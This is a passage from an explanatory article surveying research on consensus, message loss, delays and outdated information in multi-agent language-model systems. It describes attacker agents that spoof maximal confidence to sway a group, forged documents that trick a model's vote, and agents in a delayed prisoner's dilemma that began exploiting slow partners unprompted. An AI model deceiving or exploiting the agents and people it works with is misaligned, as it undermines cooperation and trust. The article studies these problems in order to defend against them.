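Some of the filter's benefit was unrelated to attackers. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove the six lowest and six highest proposals in groups with no attackers, the success rate rose from 60% to 100%. With 15 agents, that leaves at most three proposals, all close to the middle, so there is little room for disagreement.

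On a less densely connected network, the filter made little difference. Anand and Pappas checked that this network met the theoretical condition for up to four attackers. With four or fewer, the agents already agreed most of the time without the filter.

### A claim of tolerating six faulty agents out of seven

Trimming works for numbers, but most questions for language-model agents have answers that can't be sorted from low to high. Two methods sort them by estimated quality instead. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). Each answer comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it scores higher than the agent's own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

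The simpler way to get the score is to have the model state how confident it is. The other is to use a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activity while it answers. This classifier was trained on answers already marked as right or wrong.

Zheng and colleagues report that the method works even when six of seven agents are faulty (85.7%). In a fully connected group using the classifier, all seven agents ended up with the right answer to every question, although only one had it at the start. This seems to conflict with the classical result that a group of seven can tolerate at most two Byzantine members.

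But the "Byzantine" agents in these experiments were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the tests with the classifier, the honest agent used Llama 3.1 8B and the six faulty ones used the older Llama 3 8B. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. The faulty agents never lied about their confidence, colluded or sent different messages to different members, all of which the classical bound allows for.

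The task is also different. A maths problem has a correct answer that a capable agent can work out or check alone, so one honest agent can reject any number of wrong answers. A Byzantine general can't work out alone whether to attack, because that depends on what the other generals will do. The hospital robots are in the same position when they decide which of them should fetch the medicine. CP-WBFT therefore shows that a group can sometimes identify its most competent member, which is useful, but not that the group could withstand six attackers.

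The version with self-reported confidence, which doesn't need access to a model's internal activity, also did worse. On questions about which requests are safe to answer, average accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 30% in a fully connected group, and fell from 20% to 8.6% when the agents were connected in a tree. On maths questions, accuracy in a fully connected group rose from 70% to 90%. But for 70% of the first answers to be right, the six supposedly faulty agents must have been right about two-thirds of the time.

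### Scoring other agents' answers

An attacker can exploit CP-WBFT by claiming to be completely certain. Self-Anchored Consensus, which Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, removes this weakness by having the receiver do the scoring:

1. Each agent answers the question and asks its own model to score the answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
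3. It scores every answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender claims.
4. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the *F* lowest. If there are fewer than *F*, it discards them all.
5. Its model revises its answer in light of the remaining ones and their scores, or keeps it if none of them is better.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.

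Suppose *F* is 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Four of the neighbours' answers score lower than its own. The agent discards the lowest three and revises its answer using those that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

Lee and colleagues took this idea from W-MSR and use *r*-robustness, the measure of direct links between separate parts of a network, to decide how well connected the agents must be. If the network is (*F* + 1)-robust, every agent still has at least one neighbour's answer after filtering, and discarding messages does not split the network. The answers that a reliable agent keeps also score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. Because this guarantee is about scores, it is useful only if the model can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may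 give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

They compared the two methods in groups of seven agents. In the first three tests below, each group had four agents with a stronger model, two with a weaker model and one attacker. In the last test, each group had four agents with the stronger model and three attackers. The attackers gave answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The last two columns show how often the majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer.

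| Test | Stronger model | Its accuracy before discussion | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The ranges cover different network layouts. Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than CP-WBFT in every test, but the attack targeted the one signal that CP-WBFT relies on and Self-Anchored Consensus does not use. Lee and colleagues tried no other kind of attack, so it is unclear how well Self-Anchored Consensus would handle wrong answers written specifically to get high scores from the scoring model.

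The method mostly protected the strong agents from bad advice and did little to improve them. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every contest problem correctly on their own and did slightly worse after six rounds of discussion. Weaker agents sometimes gained more, going from 25% to 38% on the maths problems in one layout. With six rounds of discussion, seven agents need 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls for each question. If a designer already knows which agent is strong and trustworthy, asking it directly takes far fewer calls and is about as accurate. The method makes more sense when nobody knows which agents to trust.

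### Tests with newer models

Most of the models tested so far are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest models. In most of the experiments, every message also arrives, which makes agreement easier than it would be on a real network with intermittent contact.

*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) used somewhat newer models, again without delays or attackers. Five agents had to agree on the design of an emergency medical app. Each had a role, such as security reviewer or cost optimiser, and rated six design choices from 0 to 1. The disagreement *D* measures how far the agents' ratings are from the group's average, and the group had reached agreement once *D* fell to 0.05.

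The theory behind the study treats each round as a weighted average, which shrinks the disagreement by at least a fixed factor:

*D(k + 1) ≤ λ D(k)*.

With the weights in this study, *λ* is 0.25 when all five agents exchange proposals and about 0.72 when they form a ring, each exchanging proposals only with its two neighbours. The full exchange should therefore need fewer rounds, but each round uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas use the full exchange until *D* falls to 0.2 and then switch to the ring. They also prove what size of token budget is enough to guarantee agreement.

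The table compares one run of each combination with the most rounds that the formula allows if code does the averaging.

| Who exchanges proposals | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Limit for exact averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 | 9 | 9, ran out of budget | 2–3 |
| Neighbours in a ring | 17 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| Everyone, then the ring | 9 | 14 | 11 | 6 |

All the groups were slower than exact averaging, and the Claude group with full exchange used up its budget just short of agreement. The agents received the weights only as guidance in their prompts and chose their new ratings themselves. With full exchange, disagreement among the GPT agents rose in two late rounds. The prompts also included an instruction to move towards agreement every round. In trials without it, disagreement often grew, and some groups ran out of tokens. The budget guarantee holds for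 agents that average exactly by the formula, which these agents did not reliably do.

Switching from full exchange to the ring did save tokens. The GPT group used about 42,000 when it switched, compared with 68,000 using full exchange throughout and 61,000 using only the ring.

Agreement is harder when agents have competing incentives. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue, and each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. An agent earned £0.20 if all 36 chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if they all chose the other one, and nothing if they failed to agree.

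Six older open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180, or 71.7%, though it played under fewer conditions. Its success depended heavily on the shape of the network.

| Network | Games won out of 30, with messages to neighbours | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 30 | 28 |
| Mostly local links, with some long-distance ones | 30 | 23 |
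| Nine tight groups of four, with few links between groups | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol agents usually followed the majority of their neighbours. In a tightly connected group, most of an agent's neighbours already share its colour, so the agent has no reason to change even if the next group has chosen the other colour. The eight agents running W-MSR got stuck in much the same way when they had too few links to the other group. Messages helped because the agents used them to describe the network beyond their immediate neighbours, such as a larger blue cluster.

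Larger models sometimes agreed less often than smaller ones in this game. When the older models could send messages to the whole network, Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 games, while Qwen 2.5 72B agreed in none. Small changes in the design also affected how often models agreed. Mistral Large agreed in 28 of 30 games when it could only message everyone at once, but in 13 when it could also message individual neighbours.

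### Agreement and accuracy

A group can agree and still be wrong. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that four of the eight models tested confidently adopted false claims. Network connectivity did not explain the outcome, unlike in the colour game.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) measured agreement and accuracy separately, using models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Agents had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles, and each agent had one piece of the necessary information. In the easier task, four agents had to combine their facts. In the harder task, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. After ten rounds, code calculated the median of the agents' estimates, which became the group's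 decision.

| Task and messages | Median accurate | Members agree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, with explanations | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Easier, numbers only | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Harder, with explanations | 68% | 42% | 38% |
| Harder, numbers only | 1% | 16% | 0.4% |

Each row covers 240 runs. Explanations made a large difference because they let agents pass on the facts behind their estimates. In 72 of the 240 runs of the harder task with explanations, the median was right but the agents still disagreed. Gao told them only that the median would count and never asked them to agree, so this doesn't show that they were unable to. Results also differed greatly between models. In the harder task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups were accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol groups were in only five.

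Gao also tested what happened when members left. Without any changes, groups were accurate and agreed in 43 of 48 runs. When one member left without notice, groups still did both in 41 of 48 runs if that member had shared its explanations, but in 20 if it had sent only numbers. Gao ran each combination only once, but the difference is large. It suggests that agents in a group that expects to lose contact should share their reasons early, because the others can still use them after the sender has gone.

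### Separating the model's work from the agreement rule

In these experiments, asking models for proposals and using ordinary code to turn those proposals into a decision usually worked better than asking the models to agree. Code that trimmed the proposals let groups of agents running a very small model agree almost every time, and Gao's median often gave the right answer while the models still disagreed.

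Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) made this comparison directly in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*. In their simulation, four defenders tried to keep intruders out of a protected area. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. In one team, a commander's model assigned every task. In another, each agent chose its own task. In the third, each agent's model adjusted the agent's bids for tasks, and an auction algorithm assigned the tasks. The agents exchanged bids, and an agent that received a higher bid for its task gave that task up.

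Intruders got through in 15% of runs against the auction team, compared with 32% against the commander and 29% against the independent agents. The auction stopped two defenders from chasing the same intruder. Bursts of lost messages, limited radio range and false reports each raised the commander's failure rate by 10 to 18 percentage points, but changed the auction team's by no more than five. Giving the cheap model more control over how the bids were calculated raised the auction team's failure rate by 38 points, so the benefit depended on how much the designers left to the model. The simulation paused while the models were answering, but real intruders would keep moving.

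For decisions without numbers or bids, the code can run a protocol such as PBFT. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such design, in which some models' votes can count for more than others'. This design has the same limits as PBFT on faulty members and network timing.

PBFT works only if honest members follow it exactly, and the agreement experiments suggest that language models can't be relied on to do this from a prompt. They don't have to if the designer keeps them out of the protocol itself:

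- One agent's model writes a proposal, such as "pay invoice 12", and the code sends that exact text to everyone. The other agents vote on this text, so it doesn't matter that their own models would have worded it differently.
- Each agent's model says only whether it accepts the proposal. The code signs the vote, counts the votes it receives and checks for a quorum.
- Once an agent has voted, its code refuses to send a conflicting vote in the same round, even if the model changes its mind.

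An indecisive model can then delay a decision, but it can't cause two conflicting ones. The same is true if an attacker tricks the model with a forged document, because the attacker controls how that agent votes but not the code that sends the vote. An attacker who takes over the whole computer can also change the code, so that agent counts towards the *f* Byzantine members the protocol can tolerate.

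*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, credits only one design with a real guarantee of physical safety, in which the model proposes an action and a separate, certified filter decides whether to allow it. According to the survey, nobody has yet put into practice a consensus theory for messages in ordinary language.

The protocol will still approve a fraudulent invoice if most of the models wrongly accept it, perhaps because they are copies that make the same mistake, so the designer also needs checks that don't depend on the models' votes, such as a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers.

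## What happens when messages between language-model agents are lost or delayed?

Groups of language-model agents already run into communication failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which collects problems that developers have reported, includes a case in which a network or proxy problem kept agents from reaching each other. Researchers measure how much damage such failures do by deliberately disrupting messages and comparing the results with undisturbed runs.

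### Breaking messages on purpose

Zhou and colleagues did this in October 2026 in more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks came from five areas: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. In each task, a worker agent gathers evidence, such as a table from a web page, and another agent uses it to decide on the result. The agents worked in one of three arrangements:

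- *Sequential*: a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent form a single chain.
- *Flat*: the chain is the same, but an extra link carries a copy of the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.
- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor gives the worker the task, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

The flat arrangement is therefore not a group of equals who all talk to each other, but a chain with one extra link.

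The researchers disrupted three kinds of message. A *request* is an instruction to an agent or tool, an *observation* is the result returned by a tool or website, and an *evidence handoff* is the worker's findings, sent to the agent that checks them or decides. The main experiment had one condition in which a request was lost and five that affected the handoff: it was lost, missed its deadline, arrived incomplete, arrived with altered content, or was replaced by an old message. Further runs covered lost and altered observations. Each combination ran three times with each of three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

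The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs of the main experiment, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The success rate in those runs was 53.0% for the flat arrangement, 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

These rates include more than wrong answers, because in many tasks a run succeeded only if the expected evidence had also reached the agents that needed it. In one forum task, a run with the right final answer still counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message missing three required pieces of evidence.

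### A second path to the evidence

The flat arrangement did better because its extra link gives the decision agent its own copy of the evidence. The agent still has that copy if the handoff from the worker to the verifier is lost, whereas the sequential chain has no other way to deliver the evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared matched runs to see where the extra link helped.

| Message | Fault | Difference in success, flat against sequential (percentage points) |
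|---|---|---|
| Request | lost | at most 0.5 |
| Observation | lost | at most 0.7 |
| Observation | altered | at most 0.3 |
| Evidence handoff | lost | 66.5 |
| Evidence handoff | altered | 42.3 |

The extra link starts at the worker, so it helps only once the worker has the evidence. If the request never arrives, the worker has nothing to send by either route.

The size of the overall advantage therefore depends on which messages fail. The five differences in the table average about 22 points, but the gap in the main experiment is about 50 points (53.0% versus 3.3%). Five of the six faults in that experiment affected the handoff, the only place where the extra link helps. The advantage would probably be smaller on a network that disturbed all messages equally.

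Some tasks let agents recover lost information without an extra link. In website administration, the worker looks at one page after another, so it may see the missing information again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which DeepSeek agents lost an observation. In 82 runs, the worker later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the same agents lost the handoff instead, every run failed because the worker had already finished browsing and never looked again. In the forum, software and office tasks, no matched run recovered from a lost request or observation under any arrangement.

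### Failures that raise no alarm

A *silent failure* produces no immediate error signal. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The rate depended mostly on whether the receiver still got a readable message.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence handoff only partly delivered | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
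| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence handoff lost or too late | 0% |

An agent waiting for a message that never comes will eventually time out, which makes the loss visible. An incomplete message is harder to detect, especially in ordinary language. Suppose a hospital agent writes, "Ward 3 needs two doses. Do not give them before the blood test." If the second sentence is lost, the first still reads like a complete instruction.

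The extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Because the flat arrangement prevented most of the visible failures, silent ones made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% in the sequential arrangement. A team that adds a backup route and then sees far fewer errors may still have nearly as many hidden ones.

The most harmful fault also varies by task. In flat runs, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks but only 3.1% of software tasks to fail. Partial delivery caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and all software tasks to fail. A designer can't assume that a system that withstands one of these faults will withstand the other.

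### When a better model helps

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the arrangement with changing the model, using 1,408 matched cases on which every model and arrangement was tested. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. Even a very capable model can't use evidence that never reaches it. But the comparison involved only three models, none among the strongest of 2026, and each had its own provider or server settings.

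The choice of model matters much more when an agent can ask again. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as the main agent in 1,000 tasks. The main agent had to find out which of three candidates, if any, met a set of conditions and then calculate a number, using facts that only the other agents had. In each disturbed version of a task, one of the other agents ignored the first request, left out a detail, or gave a plausible answer about the wrong place, period or measure. A suitable follow-up question always brought the right information. These are the results for five of the models.

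| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | First request ignored | Detail missing | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 89.3% | 73.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 9.0% |

Twelve of the 13 models lost at most 3.3 percentage points when a colleague ignored the first request. They noticed the silence and asked again, though some took longer than necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged five rounds instead of about two. Replies about the wrong context hurt performance far more because many agents never questioned them. Claude Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%, although the two performed almost equally well with reliable colleagues.

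The two studies are compatible. In most of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, nothing in the workflow fetched lost evidence again, so the model had little opportunity to recover. Huang and colleagues always left a way to obtain the right answer, so the result depended on whether the model used it. During a partition, an agent can't reach agents on the other side however often it asks, so its situation is closer to the one Zhou and colleagues studied.

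### Resending and checking

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. The first resends lost messages and recognises duplicates, so that no agent carries out the same action twice. The second checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires and fetches that evidence again if it doesn't.

The two protections repaired different failures. Resending messages and removing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages got lost or arrived twice, but did little for damaged evidence. Checking the evidence raised success from 55.6% to 100% for partial messages, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence carried a wrong identity. Of the 106 failures without protection, the first method repaired 72 and the second repaired only the other 34, so a system needs both.

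Those perfect scores come from one family of tasks. On forum tasks, checking raised success from 44.4% with partial messages and 33.3% with altered ones to 77.8% in both cases. Runs without faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so checking removed the damage from the faults but not the agents' other mistakes.

Checking works only if the agents can still get sound evidence from somewhere. Zhou and colleagues showed this by corrupting a growing share of the deliveries, with 18 runs per condition.

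| Corrupted deliveries | Sequential: successes without → with protection | Flat: successes without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and its replacements | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Resending corrupted evidence doesn't help, so the agent has to go back to the original source. The second path also has to fail independently of the first, so the two shouldn't share a router or model provider.

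The check adds little overhead if the agents fetch evidence again only when something is missing. In undisturbed runs, the workflow then made 13% to 15% fewer web requests than when it fetched the evidence again every time. But someone has to specify beforehand what a complete message contains, which is easier for an invoice than for an open-ended research report.

Ordinary code should also handle duplicates where it can, because models do this poorly. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests agents whose helpers' reports arrive at different times. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1 out of 100. Models averaged 8.6 on duplicated or replayed reports and 12.2 on failed helpers, compared with 60.7 on slow resources. A timestamp, as in PBFT, lets a program recognise an exact repeat without using a model.

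### The cost of one late message

A message that arrives late but intact may still slow down the whole team. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added a single delay of one second to each run and measured how much longer the run took. They divided the extra time by the length of the delay:

*amplification = extra running time / added delay*.

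A value of 1 means that a one-second delay adds one second. Results reported in August 2026 cover a simple demonstration, in which a planner sends one message to a coder, and ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test software together. Each condition included 30 programming tasks, each run five times.

| System | What arrived one second late | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
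|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | a reply from the model | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | a message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | a reply from the model | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | a message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, a message that arrived one second late lengthened the run by almost a minute on average, but the median increase was less than seven seconds. The mean was much higher because some runs took far longer. A late message caused a larger mean increase than a late model reply but a smaller median increase, so the results don't show which is worse in general.

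Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the amplification to the delay's effects on the many later messages and model calls. But they don't trace the step that turns one second into a minute, and the delay did not change the message's content. Some of the extra time may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently and undisturbed runs of the same task can vary in length. The experiment is a good reason to test large workflows with small delays, but 59 is not a reliable multiplier for other systems.

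Delay can also change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. With longer delays, the agents began to take advantage of slow responses without being told to. With very long delays, there were fewer cycles of exploitation, and cooperation recovered. Agents that share a goal have less reason to exploit each other, so exploitation matters most when agents work for different owners.

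### Talking before acting

Agents can also block each other when no message is late. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they reach a *deadlock*, in which each waits for a second fork that never becomes free. Two hospital robots would deadlock in the same way if one held the only trolley, the other held the lift, and each needed both.

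In a test based on the dining philosophers problem, five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash acted at the same time without exchanging messages. They deadlocked in 90% of runs, including runs in which some agents had not eaten enough after 30 steps. One round of messages before each action barely changed the deadlock rate, but three rounds did make a difference.

| Rounds of messages before each action | Deadlocks | Runs |
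|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 30 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 30 |
| 3 | 0% | 20 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 20 |

With one round of communication, all the agents announce their plans at once and can't respond to each other. Further rounds let them revise their plans, but required four to five times as many model calls. Observing no deadlocks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

A fixed rule worked just as well without messages. The prompt gave each philosopher a number and told even-numbered ones to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then compete for the same first fork, and the loser waits without a fork, so the five can't all hold one fork each. Agents with this rule never deadlocked in 20 runs, and they ate more meals than agents with three rounds of messages. Letting the agents remember the last three or five steps had no detectable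 effect.

Such a rule has a clear advantage for a group with intermittent contact because agents can follow it while they are cut off, whereas negotiation requires the link to last through several rounds. Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not interrupt the discussions, but their result for a single round suggests that a discussion cut short may be of little use.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, was tested with more than one round. Without messages, the other four models deadlocked in 25% (GPT-5.2) to 76.7% (Llama 4 Maverick) of runs, compared with 13.3% for agents that chose their actions at random. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so newer models may do better without help.

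### Dividing the work without a coordinator

A group that negotiates who does what must also send more messages than one with a fixed plan. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the difference with teams of one to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 connected programming tasks. The researchers assigned every task in advance for some teams. In the others, which they call decentralised, the agents chose their own tasks and messaged each other about their choices.

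Even a perfectly coordinated team can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *Amdahl's law* limits the speedup with *s* agents to

*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*.

With five agents, the maximum speedup is about 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel and only 1.2 times when 20% can. The decentralised teams often lost even the speedup that was possible.

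| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds by which the slowest agent exceeded the average | 2.64 | 1.42 |

The typical decentralised team was therefore slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, and started tasks before the parts they depended on existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. These errors occurred while communication was working, so an unreliable network would probably cause more of them.

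One advantage of decentralised teams was that a faster agent could take over a slow agent's unfinished work, which reduced waiting. An agent that has lost contact is an extreme case of a slow one, and a strictly fixed plan leaves its tasks undone. But a takeover can cause a double delivery, as in the hospital.

The experiment included no crashes or lost messages, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave fault tolerance to future work. The experiment also had no coordinating agent that could fail, because the researchers assigned the tasks before the run began. The results support settling as much of the plan as possible in advance, but they don't show whether a team should depend on a leader that might become unreachable.

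### No test of a long separation

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a network partition splits a group of language-model agents, both sides keep making decisions for many steps, and they then reunite. Zhou and colleagues included brief partitions in their study of how network faults appear to agents, but their main experiments disturbed particular messages, and they list lasting and simultaneous faults as future work.

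Other experiments cover parts of the problem. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication altogether reduced coordination more than removing memory or limiting reasoning did, for both models tested. This does not show how a group recovers when contact returns. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) simulates delays, lost messages and gaps in updates, but for cooperating machines such as connected vehicles rather than for teams of language-model agents.

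*MeshHeal* (2026) tested lasting faults in a network of six language-model agents. With its repair method, accuracy on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions was 83.1% when all agents were healthy and 83.9% while some remained degraded. The accuracy of a comparison system, AutoGen, fell from 78.7% to 42.4%. A network can therefore sometimes stay accurate despite lasting faults, but a degraded agent that gives poor answers is a different problem from two healthy groups that can't exchange messages.

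The closest test of what happens when agents reconnect is *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026), which linked three stores of agents' knowledge on separate computers. During a simulated partition, each side received a different update about the status of the same claim, such as whether a newer rule had overruled it. After the connection returned, the stores merged their updates using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which gives the same result whatever order the updates arrive in. All the stores then had the same status for the claim in all 30 trials, compared with only 11 when each store kept the last update it received. In a further test over a real long-distance network, the stores matched again in all ten trials, typically after about three seconds.

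The agreed status can still be wrong, as with any CRDT. Lovén and colleagues also found that links between claims can differ between stores because they depend on the order in which the claims arrived. No agents acted on the conflicting information during the partition, and nobody has measured whether language-model agents would notice a double delivery in such merged records in time to warn the ward.

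## What happens when agents act on out-of-date information?

Merging two sets of records gives every agent the same facts, but some agents may already hold plans or permissions that depend on the old ones. In the hospital, out-of-date information could cause three different problems:

- *An old fact.* A doctor cancels a delivery, but agent 5 never hears about it and brings the medicine.
- *A new fact and an old plan.* Agent 5 hears about the cancellation, but it is following a plan that agent 2 wrote earlier, which still includes the delivery.
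- *A withdrawn permission.* Agent 5 checks that it may open the medicine cabinet. A nurse withdraws the permission a moment later, and agent 5 opens the cabinet anyway.

Fetching the latest facts solves only part of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or revoking it.

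### Old facts in an agent's context

When a language-model agent reads a file, the text becomes part of the model's *context*, the material the model receives with each call. If someone then edits the file, the context still contains the old text. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent reads that orders of 100 or more ship free, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order doesn't qualify for free shipping.

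Liu and colleagues measured the problem by having agents answer 40 questions from a set of files. The files contained altered facts, and as soon as an agent had read one, the test program restored the original. The agent could have read the file again, but without a warning it had no reason to. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
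|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A comparison of old and new text, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of its context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the errors came from the outdated text. Alerts helped mainly when the agent then reread a file. After an alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so and in 6 of the 22 where it did not.

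Concord, the automatic repair system, records which file, version and lines each piece of text came from. After a small edit, it updates the text in the agent's context. After a large one, it removes the text and makes the agent reread the file. But the tested version detected only edits made with one tool, and an agent cut off by a partition would get no notice of edits on the other side. Concord also doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text.

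### Noticing that a memory no longer holds

Concord can match an edit to the text it replaces. In conversation, news often makes an earlier fact false without mentioning it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice. In one of their examples, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such cases, buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asks three kinds of question about each:

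- *Direct*: does the user still cycle to work?
- *Misleading*: since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- *Practical*: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human ones 95.8% of the time.

| System | Direct | Misleading | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
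| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Even models that recognised a fact as outdated when asked directly often accepted it when a question assumed it. This matters when contact is intermittent, because an agent that has missed some news may pass on outdated assumptions in its requests. It might write, "Since agent 3 is bringing the medicine, please clear the corridor," after someone has cancelled the delivery.

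The models also did worse at inferring indirect consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly when the news concerned the same fact, such as a new home address, but only 69% when the news concerned something else that affected the fact, as the broken leg affects cycling. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

Storing new information is not enough to stop an agent from relying on outdated memories. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the newer information for 77.5% of the misleading questions but still answered 99% of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which, when new information arrives, checks which older memories still hold and marks the others as outdated. This greatly improved GPT-4o mini's answers to direct and misleading questions, but the model still failed most of the practical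 ones.

### A current requirement and an outdated plan

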